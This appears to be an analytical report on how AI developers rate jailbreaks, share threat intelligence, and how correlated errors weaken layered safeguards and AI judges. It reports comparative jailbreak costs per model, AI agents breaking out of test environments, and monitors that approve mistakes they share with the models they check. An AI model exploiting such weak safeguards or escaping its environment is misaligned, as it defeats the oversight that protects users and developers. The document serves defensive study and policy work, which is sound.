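In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks. The framework could become one of the most widely shared standards for safeguards. Business Standard reports that the forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the framework covers only jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four scores, each from 0 to 3.

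| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | The same jailbreak works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automatic attack |
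| Ease of discovery | Finding the jailbreak takes a lot of money, special access or specialized infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, though the capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower it. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

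Developers, outside researchers and governments need a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and set their own deadlines for fixes. Anthropic and the US government had disagreed in much the same way over Fable 5 in June. In July, Anthropic proposed such a scale, with four scores, partly so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms.

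Both scales have the weakness of measuring capability gain against whatever is already available, including other models. Suppose the same jailbreak works on five developers' models. Each developer could find that the other four models offer attackers the same help, and score the jailbreak zero. Under Anthropic's draft, a zero ends the scoring. Each would be right that fixing its own model alone would do little good, but if all five fixed theirs, attackers would lose the capability. The scales could therefore make a flaw look harmless because every developer has it. To avoid this, the forum could measure the gain against what attackers could do without any of the affected models.

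The forum warns that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful and should be dealt with through ordinary policies and security ratings. But companies with limited staff tend to work on whatever has the highest score. They may neglect narrow jailbreaks that are dangerous in combination, as well as everything the scale leaves out, such as fraud and manipulation. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this by letting assessors raise a rating if jailbreaks can be linked or if the formula underestimates the danger.

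The forum's framework for rating jailbreaks resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci found that fixing vulnerabilities because they had high CVSS scores was no better than choosing them at random. Choosing those that criminals were selling tools to exploit worked much better. The forum's framework may do better than CVSS because it considers how much an attacker gains over existing tools, but it needs the same kind of check against real attacks.

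### Five developers and one list

A common list of threats can reduce the average number of developers who omit a threat while raising the chance that all of them omit it. Suppose five developers write separate threat models, and each independently has a 20% chance of omitting a certain threat. On average one developer omits it, and the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If a binding list with a 5% chance of omitting the threat replaces the five threat models, the average falls to 0.25 developers, but the chance that all five omit it rises to 0.05, about 156 times as high.

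The table adds a third arrangement, in which the list is a minimum and each developer still searches for threats as carefully as before.

| | Separate threat models | Common list only | Common list plus separate searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers that omit the threat | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one omits it | 67% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Chance that all five omit it | 0.032% | 5% | 0.0016% |

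The common list is much better against an attacker who needs only one unprotected model, because the chance of finding one falls from 67% with separate threat models to 5%. It is worse for a hospital or government that relies on being able to switch to another developer's model. If harm is proportional to the number of developers with the omission, the common list is clearly better overall. Separate threat models are better only if an omission by all five developers is more than about 20 times as harmful as an omission by one.

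The third arrangement is best on every measure, but it may be hard to achieve. Once a developer has satisfied the official list, its managers may not want to pay for more searching. Other people are also likely to miss the threats that the list's authors missed. Even so, the five developers are less likely to all miss the same threat with the list plus separate searches than with separate threat models, if their searches are independent and each has less than about a 36% chance of missing a threat that isn't on the list.

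The example's most doubtful assumption is that developers omit the threat independently of one another, and dropping it strengthens the case for a common list. Suppose there is a 4% chance that nobody in the field has thought of the threat. If each developer's overall chance of omitting it stays at 20%, the chance that all five omit it is 4% even without a common list. Adopting the list raises that chance only to 5%, while still cutting the average number of omissions by three-quarters.

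### Common risk models in banking

Banking has a longer record of common rules. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has set international standards since 1988 for how much capital banks need to absorb losses. From 1996 it let banks calculate part of this requirement with their own models of Value at Risk, the loss that a set of investments should exceed only rarely, such as one day in a hundred.

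In *Sending the Herd Off the Cliff Edge* (2000), the economist Avinash Persaud argued that this could make banks act alike. When prices become volatile, every bank's model shows more risk, and banks that have reached their risk limits sell. Their sales make prices more volatile, so the models show still more risk and other banks have to sell too. Each bank is acting prudently by its own measure, but together they make the fall in prices worse. Jón Daníelsson and colleagues made a similar objection in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), pointing out that the models treated risk as unaffected by banks' own behaviour.

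Some of the best evidence comes from German bank lending after the shock of the 2008 financial crisis, which Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Paul Wachtel studied in *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2016). Some loans had capital requirements that depended on banks' risk models, while others had fixed requirements. As measured risk rose, banks cut the first group of loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than the second. The model-based requirements therefore pushed banks in the same direction. But the fixed requirements, which were more uniform, caused less of a common reaction. Banks reacted together because their models responded to the same bad news, and less uniform rules would not necessarily have prevented this.

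Other evidence suggests that common rules leave banks quite different. Philippe Jorion's *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2007) reported low correlations between US banks' trading revenues before the crisis. Banks could still herd in a crisis, when it matters most. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked banks to run their models on the same hypothetical portfolios, and some models produced capital requirements more than twice as high as others. The models evidently differed, although their capital requirements could still have risen together.

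Jeffrey Friedman and Wladimir Kraus made an argument closer to the problem of a shared threat model in *Engineering the Financial Crisis* (2011). They argued that regulators spread one mistake across the industry by setting low capital requirements for highly rated mortgage securities, and that banks would have made a variety of mistakes without the rule. But although the rule allowed the mistake, not every bank made it. Isil Erel, Taylor Nadauld and René Stulz (2014) found that holdings of such highly rated securities exceeded core capital at some large US banks but were trivial at the typical bank.

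The argument about mortgage securities is more relevant to AI than Persaud's. Unlike a bank's asset sales, which lower the value of other banks' investments, one developer's filter failure doesn't directly weaken another developer's filter. But a regulator's mistaken belief that something is safe could be a problem for AI too. Regulators responded to the financial crisis by keeping the common standard and adding a leverage ratio. This is a minimum level of capital that doesn't depend on how risky a bank's assets are, so a bank still needs some capital against an asset that a risk model wrongly rates as safe.

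### The case for harmonization

The strongest reason to harmonize rules is that some developers' safeguards are far worse than others'. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that tests models, reports the results of attacking four leading models with combinations of publicly documented jailbreaks. Finding a jailbreak that worked on most harmful requests in a subject cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 in spending. Strong safeguards at two companies therefore do little to stop an attacker who can use all four models.

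FAR.AI responded by publishing a minimum standard, a list of known attacks that every leading model should withstand. This standard reduces diversity only slightly, because most of its benefit comes from developers with weak defences adopting ones that others already have. A binding minimum would also protect developers from competitors who save money by doing less. Banks' experience with a common capital standard is encouraging. A 1999 review for the Basel Committee by Patricia Jackson and colleagues found that major banks' average capital ratio rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though it could not determine how much of the rise was due to the standard.

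Common rules can also improve the threat model. A list of threats that draws on many specialists, like the EU code's, should omit fewer threats than one written by a single company, and a correction to it reaches every developer. Small companies can use the list without hiring specialists in every subject. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) suggests that harmonized practices might also help developers agree on a baseline for measuring a model's added risk. Without a shared baseline, one company may rate a risk as low when another would rate it as high.

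Conflicting rules also have drawbacks, because the staff who write several versions of a report are often the ones who could be looking for new threats. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three state laws as effectively a national standard, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. All three states also let a developer meet the incident-reporting requirement through an equivalent federal rule, if the state has approved that rule. A common reporting form of this kind saves work without prescribing which threats to look for.

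The case for common minimum defences, common reporting and a common list of known dangers is therefore strong, but the case for treating that list as the limit of the search is much weaker. Illinois's auditors, for example, will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, but the law does not require them to look for threats that the framework omits. Legislators could add that requirement and have auditors draw up their own list of threats before reading the developer's. Nuclear regulators already require certain differences between safety systems, so a rule requiring variety would have a precedent.

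## Records of threat-intelligence sharing between developers

Developers who follow the same rules can still discover different attacks, because they have different users and testers. If they share what they find, each can defend against more attacks, but all of them then work from the same list. Exchanges between AI developers are too new to show which effect matters more. Security companies and online platforms have shared similar information for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results.

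### What AI developers exchange

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. They can share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to access a model without authorization, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, which includes writing tests and creating training data to close known gaps.

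The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that the forum had used the information-sharing agreement to develop test datasets for cyber and biological risks. The update credits the exchange with helping members improve their safeguards but does not report how many of the shared jailbreaks were new to the recipients, a figure that would show how much coverage the exchange added.

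The forum also helps its members detect copying of their models. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information about adversarial distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers in breach of the terms of service. A copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. Sharing information about who is copying can help the companies block the same people without making their filters for harmful requests more alike.

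A second scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition, drafted it after AI agents broke out of test environments in July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange that would analyse incidents, look for recurring failures and publish guidance, possibly including tests and detection rules.

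| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Six large developers | Open to developers, customers, cloud companies, researchers and others |
| Main subject | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Security incidents and near misses involving AI agents |
| Duty to share | None | Initial report within four business days |
| Who gets the results | Mostly members | Members and the public |
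| Status | In use since 2025 | Draft published in August 2026 |

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report under the draft any agent that entered an outside system without permission, even if the agent believed the system was a simulation. They would also report some near misses. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* expects these to be the most valuable reports, because companies never publish cases where an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails. Near-miss reports would also help correct the bias in accident reports, which mostly cover cases where every barrier failed.

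SAFE may struggle to get the reports it needs. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) noted in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance. In September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments. SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, which spares pilots some penalties for unintentional violations they report, but the SAFE draft gives companies no legal protection for what they disclose.

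The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a national centre for sharing threat intelligence. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the forum's director told Congress that many developers already had their own voluntary channels with the government, and recommended strengthening these instead of building new institutions. These separate channels make developers' defences alike only if the government passes on what it learns to other developers.

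### The antitrust constraint

Competitors can break antitrust law if they use information exchanges to limit competition. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown six days earlier, and the leaders of the other companies had publicly agreed. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

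The case is at an early stage. The judge refused SpaceXAI's request to be separated from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), a 16 November report that still describes the suit as a proposed class action.

The suit is about the pace of development, so it doesn't directly threaten the sharing of information about attacks. US antitrust agencies stated in 2014 that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for sharing information about threats and weaknesses, but warns that it may not cover coordination on capabilities or release dates. Of the forum's categories of information, dangerous capabilities are probably the riskiest for members to share, because what a new model can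 do is also commercially sensitive.

People familiar with the exchange on distillation told the Hindustan Times that companies were sharing less because they did not know what antitrust guidance allowed. According to Mondaq, current and former federal antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need a special exemption to cooperate on safety, but the Justice Department is reportedly considering updated guidance.

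The existing guidance has opposing effects on diversity. The 2014 statement specifically covers threat signatures and defensive measures, and sharing these makes companies' defences more alike than sharing almost anything else would. But lawyers also advise participants to keep making their own decisions, and a developer that does so is more likely to keep searching for attacks on its own.

### Two developers and a hundred kinds of attack

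Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack and, for simplicity, that a developer can stop every attack it knows about. Two developers have each independently found 60 of them. Each developer misses 40, and 16 of those are missed by both (0.4 × 0.4 × 100). If they share everything they have found, each misses only those 16.

| | Each developer misses | At least one misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
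| No sharing, each finds 60 | 40 | 64 | 16 |
| Full sharing, each finds 60 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Full sharing, each finds 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Full sharing, each finds 37 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Sharing raises the correlation between the developers' misses from 0 to 1 only because it removes every miss they did not have in common. The number of joint misses stays at 16, so the higher correlation does not mean that sharing did harm.

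Sharing can cause harm if each developer searches less because it expects the other to help. If each finds only 50 attacks, 25 get past both, so a customer who uses one developer's system to back up the other's is worse off than without sharing. Sharing still hinders an attacker who needs only one permissive model, because the number of attacks that work on at least one system falls from 64 to 25. The developers may not notice a problem, because sharing leaves each with fewer misses than it had alone unless each finds fewer than about 37 attacks.

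Developers in larger exchanges have less incentive to search for attacks themselves. If five developers each independently find 60 of 100 kinds of attack and share them, together they miss about one. If one member stopped searching, it would still miss only about 2.6, because the other four would find most of what it would have found. In a two-member exchange, a member that stopped would miss 40 instead of 16. If all five members of the larger exchange stopped searching for this reason, they would find no attacks.

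Independent search also lets developers estimate how many attacks they have not found. Before sharing, the two lists of 60 would have about 36 attacks in common. Multiplying the sizes of the lists and dividing by the overlap, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations from two separate samples, gives 60 × 60 / 36, or about 100 kinds of attack. The developers have found about 84 of these, which leaves about 16 to find. This method no longer works once they search from a common list.

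The estimate is too low if some attacks are easy for everyone to find. With 45 attacks in common, the developers would estimate a total of 80 and believe they had missed five, when they had really missed 25.

### How much threat feeds overlap

Sharing adds the most when the participants have found different things. Security companies sell lists of internet addresses, files and other signs of attack, called threat feeds, and studies have found little overlap between them. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared the feeds of two leading commercial vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4%. When an item appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month before the other.

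In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Vector Guo Li and colleagues examined 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malicious files, and found that most items appeared in only one feed.

These results suggest that each company sees a small part of what attackers do, so pooling their data could show them much more. But attackers change their addresses often, and two vendors can list different addresses for the same attack method. The methods they know probably overlap more than their address lists do.

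New information may also be of little use to the company that receives it. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (2016), Kurt Thomas and colleagues studied 45 million IP addresses that had abused six Google services over two weeks in 2015. They calculated that each service could have stopped an average of 14% of its abuse by using reports from the others, but blocking every reported address would have shut out an unacceptable number of legitimate users. AI developers can expect the same difficulty when an attack depends on the details of one product.

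Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds. These customers cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. A customer could use the saved time for new searches or could search less, and the interviews can't show which is more common.

### Free riding and copied verdicts

Economic models differ on whether sharing security information reduces a company's own spending on security. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that companies spend less when they share, though they can still end up better protected because each gets more for its money. Without an incentive to contribute, however, each company tries to benefit from the others' spending. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose modeled companies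 that compete for customers and found that more sharing leads to more investment in security, and vice versa.

Both conclusions follow from the models' assumptions about costs and competition. AI developers compete for customers, which favours the optimistic model. But customers can rarely tell how much searching a developer has done, so developers have less incentive to do more.

There is some direct evidence that antivirus makers copy each other's verdicts. Many of them use VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with dozens of products and displays each product's verdict. The Russian company Kaspersky made 20 harmless files, programmed its own product to flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20. Ten days later, as Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky reported in 2010, other companies' products were also flagging the ten files, with as many as 14 products flagging the same file.

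Kalkuhl acknowledged that some products might have flagged the files because their general rules were too aggressive. Kaspersky also had a commercial interest in showing that its rivals copied. Even so, it is hard to explain why so many companies would independently flag the same harmless files within ten days. Agreement among 15 products would have made the verdict look well supported, though nearly all the support may have come from one company's deliberate mistake.

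Kaspersky's experiment tested false alarms, not missed attacks. A company that waits for other companies' verdicts would presumably also miss the attacks they miss.

A larger study found that antivirus products often agree, but it did not establish why. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Shuofei Zhu and colleagues (2020) recorded the daily verdicts of 65 products on more than 14,000 files for a year. Some groups of products gave such similar verdicts that the researchers advised against counting them as independent. Copying is one possible cause. Shared software is another, because some antivirus companies license their detection software from another company.

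In 2016, VirusTotal responded to free riding by requiring any security company that received other companies' results to add its own scanner to the site. An exchange between AI developers could likewise require contributions. That would prevent free riding, but it would not ensure that the contributions were original, since a scanner can copy its verdicts from other scanners.

### The shared database of terrorist content

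In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of terrorist images and videos. Companies contribute hashes, short codes computed from files, which other members can compare with hashes of their own users' uploads. The following year the same four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which took over the database. By 2020 the database held about 300,000 hashes.

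The database can stop known material quickly. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. Facebook detected most of these copies itself, but it also shared hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions so that other platforms could block them. The number of versions shows how narrow a finished detection rule can be, since people could get around a hash by editing the video enough.

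The legal scholar evelyn douek criticized the arrangement in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). Outsiders could not inspect the database, so they could not tell how many hashes were wrong or who had added them. One company's mistake could remove legitimate speech from many platforms at once, and small platforms could end up applying the largest companies' standards. She objected mainly to cooperation without oversight. She accepted that platforms sometimes need to work together, and that sharing is easier to justify for images of child sexual abuse, which have a clearer legal definition.

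The companies had answered part of this objection when they announced the database, promising that "matching content will not be automatically removed" and that each company would apply its own policies. Defenders of sharing also point out that small platforms could not find most of this material themselves. Both replies have some force, but the first holds only if companies check each match. Platforms with few moderators gain the most from the database and are also the most likely to delete matches without reviewing them.

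Reviewing matches also cannot reveal material that nobody has added to the database. The database originally focused on groups on a United Nations sanctions list, and Reuters reported in 2021 that it therefore consisted largely of content from Islamist organizations. A platform that relied on it would have had little protection against far-right material, apart from exceptions such as the Christchurch video. GIFCT announced that year that it would add attackers' manifestos and other material. By then, its members had shared this gap in their threat model for more than four years, though the larger platforms could also detect content in other ways.

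### What to share

These older schemes suggest that the form of the information matters as much as the amount. Nobody has measured the effects for AI safeguards, so the ratings below are judgements.

| What developers share | Coverage it adds | How alike it makes defences |
|---|---|---|
| Records of raw incidents | High for a developer with staff to analyse them, low for others | Little, because each developer can draw its own conclusions |
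| Descriptions of weaknesses | High, because one weakness can permit many attacks | Somewhat, because developers learn of the same problem but fix it separately |
| Test cases | Moderate, mostly for similar attacks | Somewhat, or a lot if everyone also trains on them |
| Finished detection rules | Immediate but often narrow | A lot, because everyone copies the rule's mistakes |

Suppose one developer writes a rule that misses 10% of the variants of an attack. If a second developer copies the rule, both miss the same 10%. If the second developer instead receives a description of the weakness and writes its own rule, that rule may miss 15%. But if the two rules' misses are independent, only 1.5% of variants get past both. The real figure would probably be between 1.5% and 10%, because some variants are hard for any rule to catch.

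A developer without the staff to write its own rule is better off copying one. Detection rules also make sense as a temporary measure for everyone while attackers are using a new method. The exchange could label such rules as temporary and include a description of the weakness, so that larger developers can replace the rules.

A shared way of rating jailbreaks, such as the forum's draft framework, could also lead members to neglect the same low-rated reports.

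### Delays and separate analysis

Under SAFE's draft, members should notify an organization as soon as possible if an AI agent has attacked it. Customers would be notified within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Developers can take longer to share explanations, and the explanations may be better as a result. The Frontier Model Forum's brief warns that reporting deadlines produce unreliable reports if they require a root cause that the company may not have found yet. Anthropic, for example, first blamed its models' break-ins more on operations than on the models, and later withdrew that explanation. If an exchange had based guidance on the first explanation, many of its members might have fixed their test environments and paid too little attention to their models' behaviour.

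An exchange could reduce this risk by sending out the facts first and asking several members to analyse them separately. SAFE's draft already sets different deadlines for an initial confidential report, a preliminary public report at 30 days and an update on fixes at 90 days. Members could write their own explanations before the public report is due and compare them only once all were finished. They would then consider an explanation that only one member had thought of before settling on a different one.

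The same approach works for lists of attacks. Two developers could search separately for three months, compare their findings, estimate how many attacks they had both missed, and then share everything. The drawback is that each would remain exposed for up to three months to attacks the other already knew about, so they would need to share anything dangerous or already in use without waiting.

The exchange could also count how many attacks each member is the first to report. A fall in that number might mean that fewer attacks were left to find, but if outside testers were still finding new ones easily, it would be more likely that members had begun to rely on one another.

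## Measurements of shared errors across models from different developers

A company that runs one safeguard model might buy a second from another developer, expecting it to make different mistakes. Researchers have tested that expectation mostly on general language models, which developers adapt into guard models or use directly as AI judges. The researchers give many models the same questions and record how often the models get the same ones wrong.

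### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They excluded questions that both got right, so two models can't look alike just because both are accurate.

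| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Actual average agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Extra agreement if the models share a developer | 7 points | 2 points |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict, and sharing a developer raised agreement only a little. In a third dataset, where 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, sharing a developer made no statistically clear difference.

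Accuracy had a larger effect. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. A buyer who replaces a weak second model with a strong one from a rival company could therefore increase the overlap in errors.

Models from different companies can also have close ties that are easy to miss. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer both got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Other ties are public, such as NVIDIA building its Aegis guard on Meta's Llama Guard. *ThinkGuard* (2025) found that these two guards behave very similarly.

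*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure, which counts all agreement between two models and subtracts the agreement expected by chance from independent models of the same accuracy. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of ten-option questions would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their agreement is 9 points above chance out of a possible 19, for a score of 0.47. The full version also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

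Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, which shows that models from different developers have become more alike in their mistakes as they have improved. Because the comparison leaves out pairs from the same developer, it can't show how much a shared developer adds to the similarity.

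This similarity affects how well one model can check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. A monitor that shares a misconception with the model it checks will tend to approve the resulting mistakes.

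### Judges from leading developers

The leaderboard models are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested AI judges on picking the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose correctly on 91–93% of 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60 and the average accuracy was only 71%.

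The study also included three of Google's Gemini models. Among the six leading judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between the three from Google, so having the same developer did not predict which judges would err together. Capability was a much better predictor, since the average correlation between a leading judge and a small open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download) was only 0.07.

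A buyer can use the two-layer formula to compare candidates for a second judge. Suppose the first judge is wrong on 8% of cases. A second judge with the same error rate, and an error correlation of 0.56 with the first, would get about 40% of the first judge's mistaken cases right. A small open-weight judge that is wrong on 34% of all cases, the average in the study, would get about 55% of them right if the correlation is 0.07. The weaker judge would catch more of the first judge's mistakes, but it would disagree with the first judge on about 35% of all cases, compared with 6% for the more accurate second judge, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

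Adding more companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

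All nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine judges whose errors were independent would all have done so on fewer than one. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes. In about half of their verdicts on the 51 items, the models labeled something a contradiction when most people did not, which could mean that the models share a broader definition of contradiction.

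Shared errors can also come from questions that are hard for everyone, as in the probability models. Both studies checked for this and found that difficulty explained little of the overlap. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured it by how well the small open-weight models did. A question could be hard for every leading model without being unusually hard by either measure, so these estimates may understate the effect of difficulty. If they do, buying a model from another leading developer won't help with the errors that difficulty causes.

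### Comparing models by how their outputs compress

If company names are a poor guide, a buyer needs another way to find models that really differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to identify such models using only the text that models produce. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, which form 703 pairs.

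They compared responses with a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If response B repeats patterns from response A, compressing the two together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Writing C for the size after compression, the distance between the responses is

(C(AB) − the smaller of C(A) and C(B)) / the larger of C(A) and C(B)

Suppose A compresses to 400 bytes and B to 500. If they have no patterns in common, the two together compress to 900 bytes and the distance is (900 − 400)/500 = 1. If together they compress to 600 bytes, the distance is 0.4.

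Two responses can also compress well together just because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou randomly scrambled the characters in each response 20 times and measured the distances again. For each prompt, they used the scrambled distances to predict the real ones, then subtracted the prediction from the real distance. The pair's final distance is the average of these differences over all prompts. It is high when two models arrange their text more differently than expected from the characters they use.

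Tieman and Markou then tested whether distant pairs of models share fewer mistakes on other tasks. Each model made five attempts at each question from ten benchmark families, including mathematics, science and reasoning. For each pair of models, they matched every attempt by one model with every attempt by the other. Among the pairs of attempts with at least one wrong answer, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer.

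Some of this agreement is due to chance, and some wrong options attract nearly every model. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of attempts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4% of matches and at least one would be wrong in 36%, so both would be wrong in 11% of the matches where at least one is. Tieman and Markou multiply this 11% by how often the other 36 models give the same wrong answer as each other when they are wrong on the same questions. If they do so half the time, the expected agreement is 5.6%. If the actual agreement is 20%, the chance-corrected score is (0.20 − 0.056)/(1 − 0.056), or 0.15. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

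Pairs with more distant outputs shared fewer wrong answers. After adjustment for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning, the average rank correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative in all ten benchmark families, although in six of them the family's own interval included zero. The chance-corrected score fell from 0.167 for the closest group of pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. When pairs were sorted instead by how much their responses differed in meaning, the score was almost the same for the closest group (0.141) and the most distant (0.139).

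The association is consistent but weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank on shared errors, and it shrinks to −0.148 without the adjustment for meaning. The result also depends on the scrambling step. With the uncorrected compression distance, pairs that measured as more different shared slightly more errors (a correlation of 0.101), so a buyer who skipped that step could choose the wrong pair. Even the most distant group agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou do not settle whether choosing distant models makes a combined system more reliable.

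A buyer can use the method without harmful requests, correct answers or access to a model's internals, so it could be an easy way to choose which models to test thoroughly.

### From benchmark answers to missed harms

Wrong answers on benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for harmful requests that a safeguard misses. Two filters that both miss a request have always given the same wrong answer, so the relevant measure for a stack of safeguards is how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out this rate, and Tieman and Markou's combines it with the choice of wrong option. The tests of judges choosing between two answers are a closer match, because each question has only one wrong answer.

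Some shared errors on benchmarks come from errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark also used by Goel and colleagues and by Tieman and Markou. Seven questions out of more than 12,000 can't explain the overall results, but more accurate models make fewer real errors, so bad questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Tests of safeguards have the same problem. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of one guard model's apparent errors to ambiguous or questionable labels.

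Safeguard failures can also have different causes from benchmark errors. A model usually gets a chemistry question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, but a filter may classify a request correctly and still allow it because the developer's policy does not forbid it. Two developers with different policies might therefore share fewer safeguard failures than their models' benchmark errors suggest, while two that train on the same red-team dataset might share more.

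Harmful answers provide some evidence that the developer affects which models fail together. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. On 509 prompts, at least one model gave a harmful answer. Only one model did so on 159 of these, and all seven did on 18. On 43 prompts, all three of Google's Gemma models failed and no other company's model did. For those 43, any of the four Llama and Qwen models would have worked as a backup to a Gemma model, but another Gemma model would not.

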